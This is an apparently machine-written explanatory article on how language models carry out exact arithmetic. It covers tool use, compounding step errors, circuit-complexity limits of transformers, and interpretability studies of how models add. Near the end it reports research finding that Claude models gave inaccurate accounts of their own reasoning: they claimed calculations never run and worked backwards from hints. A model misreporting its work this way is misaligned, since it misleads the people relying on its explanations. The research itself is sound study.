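# How reliably language models carry out exact computation without tools, and what a code interpreter changes

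## What counts as computing without tools

Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Many different outputs can be acceptable for an essay or a translation, but a deterministic computation, such as doing arithmetic or working out what a program will print, has only one correct result, fixed by the rules and the input. How often a model gets these computations right depends heavily on the resources it has, above all on whether it can pass the calculation to an ordinary program.

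The schoolbook method calculates 347 × 86 by adding 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, which gives 29,842. An answer of 29,742 is wrong, even though it is off by only about a third of one percent.

Another example is a five-line Python program that *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) used to train a network. The program sets a variable j to 8,584, adds 920 to it eight times in a loop, then adds 1,500 and 7,567 and prints the total, 25,011. Each move in a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi also has only one correct result. In that puzzle, a player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. If the large disc is on the left peg, the middle one in the centre and the small one on the right, moving the small disc to the centre leaves the large disc alone on the left, the small disc on top of the middle one, and nothing on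 the right.

All of these need state, the values that must pass correctly from one step to the next: partial products and carries, the current j, the positions of the discs. A program's execution trace is the ordered record of its steps and its variables' values. In the loop above, j goes from 8,584 to 9,504, then to 10,424 and so on up to 15,944, and an error at any step makes the final result differ from the correct 25,011.

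### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list of words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and numbers. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens. The list has 248,320 entries for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that Mohsenvand trained to do long arithmetic in *Sketchpad* (2026). Tokenisers differ in how they cut up numbers. The Llama model in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) has a single token for every whole number up to 999, whereas the Qwen2.5 models in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) take numbers digit by digit. So 347 is three tokens for Qwen2.5 but only one for Llama, and that one token does not show that the number contains a 3, a 4 and a 7.

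A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the next token. The tokens go through a fixed stack of layers, 24 of them in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that a model therefore cannot adapt the amount of computation to a problem's difficulty before it has to produce an output.

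The scores become probabilities, and ordinary code then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce 29842 on one run and a different answer on the next. The code adds the chosen token to the input, and the model runs another forward pass. A model that writes numbers digit by digit needs five passes to write 29842.

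This loop lets a model get around the fixed stack by writing out its working before the answer. The method is usually called written reasoning or chain of thought; Nye and colleagues called theirs a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, their model first wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and only then 86. A longer problem gets more text and so more passes. The carry, right or wrong, stays in the text, where later passes can read it, so it need not persist in the network's internal activity. Nye and colleagues also expected the written form to keep small errors from building up, because a written carry is either 0 or 1, with nothing in between.

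### Four test conditions

When a tester asks a model to multiply 347 by 86, the model can reach an answer in quite different ways, and reports often call all of them "the model's arithmetic".

The model may have to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* uses a strict form of this test. Each prompt asks for only a number and ends with an equals sign, and the test keeps only problems whose answer is a single token, so the whole calculation has to fit into one forward pass. A longer answer usually takes several passes, but the model still can't write out intermediate steps.

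The tester may instead allow written reasoning, so the model can write down 27,760 and 2,082 before adding them. It still has to produce both numbers itself and can get either wrong. Answering at once and after written reasoning both fall under the no-tool condition, in which the model cannot run code, use a calculator or search.

With a code interpreter, the model writes a line such as print(347 * 86), a program outside the model runs it, and the text 29842 comes back as the tool return. The model reads this text and copies it into the reply. The model no longer does the multiplication, but it still has to write the right expression and report the result faithfully. It can fail at this too. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter runs a wrong program just as reliably as a right one.

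The remaining condition is a scaffold, ordinary code around the model that splits a task, stores state or combines several answers. A scaffold could request 347 × 80 and 347 × 6 in separate calls, keep the two results, and request their sum in a third. It could also ask the whole question forty times and return the most common answer. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) reported that OpenAI's Codex model scored 65.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, without this kind of voting and 78.0% with it. The model wrote out its reasoning and had no calculator in both cases.

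Scaffolds are hard to classify because they combine freely with the other conditions and can take over part of the work without doing any arithmetic. If outside code stores the partial products, for example, the model no longer has to keep track of them. Mohsenvand's Sketchpad leaves much of this work to conventional code, which lays out the problem and moves from column to column while the network supplies every digit of the result. Whether that counts as computing without tools depends on what one wants to know. It shows that the network can do each step, but not whether it could have kept track of its position in the calculation without the code.

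A model's score on exact computation is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the output or the intermediate state of 371 programs, with tools, retrieval and code execution switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with its reasoning setting on high and 25.2% with reasoning off. Both are no-tool scores for the same model on the same tasks. For this model, "off" meant the provider's minimal setting, which may not mean zero reasoning. Scores are even harder to compare when only one model has a tool. At the launch of o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with a Python interpreter available, and warned in the same passage against comparing that figure with the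 scores of models that had no tools.

People who use a chat app often cannot tell whether the model used a tool to compute an answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Code execution tool*, once a developer has made the tool available, Claude decides whether running code would help. It runs code for large numbers or many steps and answers simple arithmetic directly, so it may use the tool for one multiplication and not for another in the same conversation. Web search and web fetch turn on code execution automatically. OpenAI also trained o3 and o4-mini to choose when to use a tool, and its help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* tells users that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data tasks and that they should review the code. An app may well display the code it ran, but the digits of the answer look the same either way, so a correct 20-digit product in a chat window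 is poor evidence of what the network can do alone. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by running each task in a fresh session with the tools disabled.

### How small errors add up

Even a small error rate per step can make a long computation likely to fail. Let p be the step accuracy, the share of single steps that a model carries out correctly given the state before the step. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. Multiplying two 14-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 14 × 14 = 196 single-digit multiplications, not counting the additions. At p = 0.99, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99^196, or about 14%.

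One can also turn the question round and look for the number of steps at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to some level s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If s is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the formula gives 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones.

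| Step accuracy p | Chance of 196 correct steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14% | about 69 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 82% | about 693 steps | about 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 98% | about 6,931 steps | about 100 steps |

For p close to 1, ln(p) is nearly −(1 − p), so the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon about ten times longer, though a one-step test would hardly show the improvement. A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models but would be unacceptable in a calculator. If 99 runs in 100 have to be right, a model with 99.9% step accuracy can manage only about ten steps, as the last column shows.

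The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the run fail. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration and measure actual runs separately. The number of steps, n, can also vary with the method used. A person reading the loop above may notice that adding 920 eight times is the same as adding 7,360 once, which reduces eight steps to two. Models may also find such shortcuts or recognise a familiar algorithm, and Chen and colleagues point out that you can't tell from accuracy alone which method a model used.

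### Accuracy on a sample and a guarantee on every input

Every percentage so far comes from testing a model on a sample of problems and inferring how it would do on others like them. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is right on every input within its range because of how it works. Testing cannot establish this for arithmetic on 20-digit numbers, because there are around 10^40 possible pairs, far too many to try. Even a perfect score on 220 randomly drawn problems is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 1.4%. A guarantee has to come from an argument about the procedure. Mohsenvand gives such an argument for a network by restricting what each step can read, so that a finite check covers inputs of any length.

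How much the missing guarantee matters depends on how easy the errors are to notice. Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 long sums and products without tools. Qwen3.5-27B failed on 99 of them, and in 93 of those cases it used up its allowance of 32,768 tokens. Such a failure is easy to notice, at least when the reply breaks off without an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol failed on only three, all of them sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. Each time it returned a finished answer in the same form as its correct ones, well within the allowance, so a reader would have had to redo the sum to notice the error.

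Errors made with a code interpreter can also be either reported or silent. If a program crashes or runs too long, the interpreter returns an error message or error code, and the model can try again. But a program that multiplies where it should divide can still run normally, and the interpreter then returns a wrong number without any warning.

### Earlier work

Attempts to make neural networks execute programs are older than today's language models. In 2014 Zaremba and Sutskever trained recurrent networks to read short programs one character at a time and predict their output. Their best training schedule reached 99% accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers, but they scored each digit with the correct earlier digits supplied. By the compounding formula, a ten-digit answer would be entirely correct about 90% of the time. In 2021 Nye and colleagues had models write out intermediate steps as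 text in a scratchpad. When a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated polynomials, with four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 8.8% for direct answers to 20.1% with a scratchpad. In 2022 two groups moved the calculation out of the network. Gao and colleagues had a model write its reasoning as a program and a Python interpreter run it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, used a similar method for word problems and financial questions. Both groups reported higher accuracy than with written reasoning alone.

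## Theory: what a transformer can compute in one pass and in many written steps

Most large language models are transformers, which are networks built from layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each position in the text collect a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then processes the result at each position separately. A layer processes all positions at the same time, but an operation that needs another's result has to come after it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations can run in sequence. A prompt ten times as long gives every layer ten times as many positions to process, while the longest chain of dependent operations stays about the same.

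Some calculations probably produce wrong answers because they need more sequential steps than the network can perform in one pass, at least once the input is long enough. This limit is not enough to explain failures at multiplication, the best-known case.

### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists make the idea precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that pass bits forward without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length n requires a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists study how size and depth grow with n, and in the three classes below, size may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

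AC0 circuits have the same depth for every input length and consist of NOT gates and of AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. TC0 adds threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 either when at least k of its inputs are 1 or when at most k are. For example, a gate that tests for at most three 1s outputs 0 on 110011, which has four. NC1 allows only gates with a small fixed number of inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of gates to the longest path. Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1 (*LED*, 2026).

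In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC0 circuits can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one forward pass. They assumed a constant number of layers, feedforward networks that need little memory to compute, and a model that does not read its own earlier output. They also assumed that each number inside the network has at most on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. Eleven bits are enough to number GPT-3's 2,048 input positions, and twenty are enough for a million. A network with this precision can therefore identify any position in a long input, but it cannot store the whole input at one position. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision.

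The intuition behind the result is that attention computes weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary sums and divisions in constant depth, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026). A fixed number of constant-depth layers also has constant depth. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), published analyses also put state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to transformers, in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit, and that this is a tradeoff for being able to train at a massive scale.

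### Rearranging five objects

Finding the final order of five objects after a long list of rearrangements may be a problem outside TC0. Suppose the objects start in the order ABCDE. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, "move the last to the front" then gives EBACD, and another swap of the first two gives BEACD. Each instruction is easy to follow, and five objects have only 120 possible orders.

Combining instructions in parallel is faster than following the list from top to bottom. The first two instructions combine into a single rearrangement that turns ABCDE into EBACD. Combining neighbouring pairs reduces 1,000 instructions to 500, then 250, and after ten rounds to one. All the pairs in a round can be combined at the same time, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the puzzle is in NC1.

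In 1989 David Barrington proved that this puzzle is also complete for NC1, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve it, they could solve every other NC1 problem too. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe can solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length.

Five is the smallest number of objects for which this argument works. Some other state-tracking tasks have shortcuts. For example, to find out whether a lamp is on after a thousand instructions to flip the switch or leave it alone, one can count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Threshold gates can do this counting in constant depth. *Learning to Read Events* credits Liu and colleagues (2023) with showing that constant-depth shortcuts exist whenever the group of rearrangements is "solvable", which means roughly that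 it breaks down into counting steps like this one. The group of all rearrangements of four objects is solvable, but the group becomes unsolvable with five.

The TC0 bound does not depend on any conjecture, but the conclusion about the five objects assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, which nobody has proved. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results as of 7 October, lists no paper whose title announces this separation among its 40 families of papers in theoretical computer science. Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, followed in late November. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. *Learning to Read Events*, also from November, still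 calls TC0 ≠ NC1 the standard conjecture.

Some open questions in complexity theory may soon be settled, though experts disagree about the pace. Fortnow thought P versus NP was still far out of reach. A day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only a network that works for every length. Ten rounds of merging are enough for 1,000 instructions. If a network used two layers for each round, 24 layers would allow twelve rounds, enough for 4,096 instructions. The theorem therefore does not explain why a model goes wrong after thirty instructions. *Learning to Read Events*, which uses the five-object puzzle, likewise notes that the bound does not establish why a model errs on inputs of a given finite length.

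### Why the depth bound does not explain failures at multiplication

Even AC0 circuits can add two numbers, although long addition looks as serial as the puzzle. In 4,967 + 5,038, for example, the units column produces a carry that runs through every other column and makes the answer 10,005. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check this condition for all columns simultaneously.

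Multiplication can be done in constant depth with threshold gates, so it lies in TC0. In binary, the schoolbook method writes down a shifted copy of one number for every 1 in the other and adds the copies. Gates can produce all the copies at once, so the difficulty is adding n numbers without n successive additions. Threshold gates can count the 1s in every column at the same time. Each count has only about log n bits, so the n numbers are reduced to about log n numbers, which a constant number of further gate layers can add. Division is also in TC0, by a theorem of William Hesse cited in *Recursion and proof theoretical characterizations of small circuit classes with modulo counting* (2026).

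The TC0 bound therefore cannot explain why a model gets a 20-digit product wrong when it answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that correctly evaluates TC0 circuits when the circuit's description is part of its input. Such a network could run a multiplication circuit, though the description would be long.

Real networks store numbers in a fixed format, often 16 or 32 bits, however long the input is. *LED* reports that constant precision lowers the upper bound from TC0 to AC0. AC0 circuits cannot multiply numbers of every length, because multiplication can be used to count. For example, 1101 × 1111 is 1,223,211, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1101. (Longer strings need zeros between the digits to make room for larger counts.) A circuit that could multiply could therefore also tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, and mathematicians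 proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot do that for all lengths. So a strictly fixed-precision transformer cannot multiply numbers of unlimited length in one pass, because of its precision as well as its depth. This bound, too, applies only to long enough inputs, because even eight bits are enough to count to 255.

The theorem is an upper bound, so membership in TC0 also doesn't guarantee that a transformer can solve a problem. Altabaa and colleagues point out that fixed-precision transformers fail on some problems in TC0. Circuit theory doesn't show how trained networks multiply internally, so finding that out requires inspecting them.

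### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 theorem does not cover models that read back their own output, as a model does when it reasons in writing. In the five-object puzzle, it can write BACDE, then EBACD, then BEACD, so that each pass has to apply only one instruction to an order already in the text. The chain of dependent operations grows with the length of the text, and the number of layers limits only the computation for each token.

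Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning lets transformers solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic that they probably cannot solve without it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave the general account. Let t(n) be the number of tokens a model may write before answering an input of length n, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. They proved that

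TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

A transformer that writes on the order of t(n) tokens before answering, where n is the input length, can solve every problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in on the order of t(n) steps. It does this by imitating the machine, writing one token per step. Any problem the transformer can solve this way can also be solved by a Turing machine with on the order of t(n) + log n cells of memory. A separate upper bound shows that a Turing machine can solve any such problem in roughly t(n)² + n² steps.

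| Written steps before the answer | What the transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Multiplication is not excluded |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n memory | No concrete problem known to benefit |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can | The five-object puzzle |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

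A logarithmic number of steps, about ten for an input of a thousand tokens, seems to add very little. *LED* gives an even tighter limit for this case, showing that a model with logarithmic fixed-point precision stays in TC0. The large gain comes when the model can write something for each item of the input. With roughly n² steps, it can also determine whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, which a single pass cannot do under standard conjectures. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The proofs use the generated text as a record of the machine's tape and find the current position on it by adding up all the machine's earlier movements.

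The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each attention head spreads its weight evenly over the positions it selects, a position cannot attend to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of its internal values separately. The upper bounds hold with or without these changes. Li and colleagues (2024) worked with finite precision, which is closer to real hardware. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that written reasoning lets a network with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally more layers.

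A polynomial number of steps can still be far too many. Schoolbook multiplication of two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million single-digit products, and Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely to be intractable in practice. When Qwen3.5-27B failed in Mohsenvand's test, it had mostly run out of tokens. This is consistent with their concern, although a token limit is only one possible cause of the failures.

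### Which solutions training finds

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows that suitable weights exist, but training on examples often fails to find them. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories, including TC0, with what transformers learned. They trained small four-layer networks on tasks of increasing size, with up to 65,536 examples and five random starts each. They counted a task as easy if a network reached 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at the largest size. TC0 was treated as predicting that 17 of the 19 tasks would be easy, because the bound does not exclude them. The networks learned eight of those 17. They failed on both tasks that TC0 predicted to be hard, which involved deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

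The networks failed to learn binary addition except on short inputs, even though AC0 circuits can add. At larger sizes, accuracy varied widely between random starts and still improved with more data, so the researchers attribute the failure to learning rather than to any limit on what the network can represent. The networks did worse on parity, the question of whether a string has an odd number of 1s. With strings of only eight bits and the largest training set, accuracy on the training examples themselves was between 49.7% and 59.1%, close to chance. Several theories had correctly predicted that parity would be hard, on the grounds that a transformer cannot express it, but a network that cannot fit its own training data on eight-bit strings is probably failing for a different reason.

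With reasoning disabled, the five large pretrained models that Altabaa and colleagues tested reliably solved only two kinds of task at the largest input size, both of which amount to finding a single item in a list. They failed to determine whether most bits in a long string are 1, a task the small networks had learned at every size. Both kinds of model are transformers, so the architecture cannot explain the difference. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5, now an older model, solved most of the tasks up to 128 items, which the theorems on written steps allow. The exceptions included binary addition, even though a linear number of written steps is more than enough for it.

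Some theorems do cover training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which training produces written reasoning that also works on longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding only the final answer can be enough to produce reasoning, given the right training data. But a proof about one training setup does not extend to the mixture of data and methods used to train a commercial model.

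The theorems on written steps also don't account for errors, because the transformer in the proof has ideal weights and a step accuracy of exactly 1. A trained model sometimes gets a step wrong, so writing more steps removes the limit on depth but also adds chances for error.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of problems with n successive steps in which nothing later reveals a wrong step. For a given reliability per call, a system that can only repeat each step, without learning whether the result is correct, needs a number of model calls proportional to n × log(n/δ) to keep the chance of overall failure below δ. If a perfect check follows every step, the number of calls grows only in proportion to n.

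## Inside the network: how trained models add and multiply

To find out how a trained model gets from "36 + 59 =" to 95, researchers examine the numbers inside the network. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into scores for the next token. GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model used in several studies of addition, has 28 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

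### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A simple way to look for information in a hidden state is to train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some quantity from that state. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the answers to problems such as 226 − 68 from the hidden states of Llama3-8B. The probes were accurate only at the last position before the answer, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the network.

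A probe can find information that no later layer uses, so it establishes only a correlation. To show that the model relies on the information, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, say "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", copy the activity of one component from the second run into the first, and check whether the output shifts from 158 towards 38. If it does, the answer depends on that component. In ablation, a blunter method, they set a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measure how much worse the model does.

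Nikankin and colleagues used such tests to isolate a small set of components that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic, measured by the score of the correct answer. The set included a few attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side in a layer. These heads mostly copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feedforward networks in the later layers then produced the answer.

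### Approximate size and last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older 48-layer model, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of new sums right. They converted the hidden state at intermediate layers into a prediction, as if the network ended there. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was often within 10 of the correct sum but seldom exact, and later layers made it more accurate.

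Their explanation rests on Fourier components, which are regular waves along the number line. For 15 + 93, a component with period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and one with period 10 raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, such as 98, 108 and 118. A component with a period of several hundred raises the scores of all numbers near 108. When the scores are added up, 108 has the highest total because every wave raises it.

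Zhou and colleagues then filtered out the slow or the fast waves from different parts of the network and measured the accuracy that was left:

| Waves removed | From feedforward networks | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (approximate size) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast (remainders, such as the last digit) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The wrong answers also fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the feedforward networks, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

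The fast waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums alone, starting from random weights, it developed no such waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller model from the same family, reached only 54% from random weights but 100% when they gave it the pretrained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token.

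### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar waves in three models without any extra training on sums. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The hidden state for a number a, they proposed, roughly follows

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

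where C is a table of coefficients fitted to the data. With a single period T, this formula describes a helix, like a spiral staircase: the number goes round a circle while also rising steadily.

A good fit would again show only a correlation, so they replaced the real values in GPT-J with the fitted ones. They started from a run with a different first number and tried to restore the correct sum. At the best layer, patching in the real hidden state raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the nine-term helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result was not just due to the formula's flexibility.

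Adding on a helix works like turning the hand of a clock. To add 36 and 59 on a dial with ten marks, the hand starts at 6 and moves forward nine marks to 5, the last digit of 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token position. The feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible next tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle layers combine the two helices, but they suspect the layers use the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

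Dials may be more robust than a plain number line, because on a line with a hundred closely spaced positions, a small error gives the wrong number. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99 with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. But adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

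The dials also help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, those errors would occur where the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not significantly more common there. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore looked at the later layers, which turn the helix into a score for each possible answer. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the correct answer is 95, 85 and 105 also score highly.

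### Many rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in the feedforward networks and found a less tidy mechanism. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the important neurons to types of rules they had defined in advance.

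To test the idea, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the corresponding rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved most problems because other rules supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. This was already true early in training.

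When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, its neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got one right. Either some neurons stayed inactive when their rule applied, or they raised the correct answer's score too little. A shortage of rules was not the cause, since the problems it got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied, on average, than the problems it got right.

In all three accounts, the model gathers evidence about the size of the sum and about its remainders in parallel, and the scores combine the two. None of the three groups found a column-by-column procedure with a carry. They disagree about how much of the mechanism Fourier features explain and whether it should be called an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argue that these features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite algorithm, but allow that it may be one of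 several methods, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect.

Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. Part of it is probably that they describe the network at different levels. A neuron that responds to even results fits both accounts, since it follows a rule of thumb and also has a period of 2. But a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is harder to describe as a wave, and when Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's most important neurons with wave formulas, they recovered only about 75% of the performance. How attention and the feedforward networks divide the work is also unsettled. Zhou and colleagues assign the last digit mainly to attention, whereas in GPT-J the feedforward networks seem to do most of the computation.

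All of this evidence concerns numbers short enough to fit into one token, up to 361 in GPT-J's case. Models that read numbers digit by digit also need a way to combine the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that such models might look quite different inside. A transformer trained only on addition can learn a more orderly method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately, worked out the algorithm it used, and copied its weights into a larger model, which reused them for subtraction as well.

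### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They approximated its feedforward networks with 30 million "features", artificial units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and mapped which features activated which others. The map contains two main paths.

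One path estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for "the sum is near 92". This estimate is a little off, but the path only needs to give an approximate sum.

The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, like an entry in a memorised addition table. That feature then activates another for sums ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

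The researchers checked the map by suppressing some of the model's features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit as before but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic predicts 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The two-path description is therefore a simplification.

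The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one reference list, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of Polymer, a journal that began in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Still, the two paths closely resemble what the other groups found in open models with different methods, so the paths are less likely to be an artefact of this method.

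Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the sum in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying method. In their view, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to add through training to predict the right number.

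The explanation correctly describes how to add, but it is poor evidence of how this model added. It could also mislead someone trying to understand an error into suspecting a forgotten carry, which did not cause the typical mistake in GPT-J.

Later passes can read and use the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but that reasoning need not match the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the square root of 64, in line with the steps it wrote. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. Even when the written steps are correct, a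 reader can't assume that they produced the answer.

### Why small transformers fail to learn multiplication

Multiplication is harder to learn than addition, although the depth bound doesn't rule it out. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared a network that learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with one that did not. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, started from random weights, and trained on the same 80,800 problems. The numbers were written with the last digit first, so the networks output each product from right to left.

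Standard training gave a network only the two numbers and their product. The network got at most about 1% of whole products right, although about 81% of individual digits were correct. Longer training did not help, and neither did a larger network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer.

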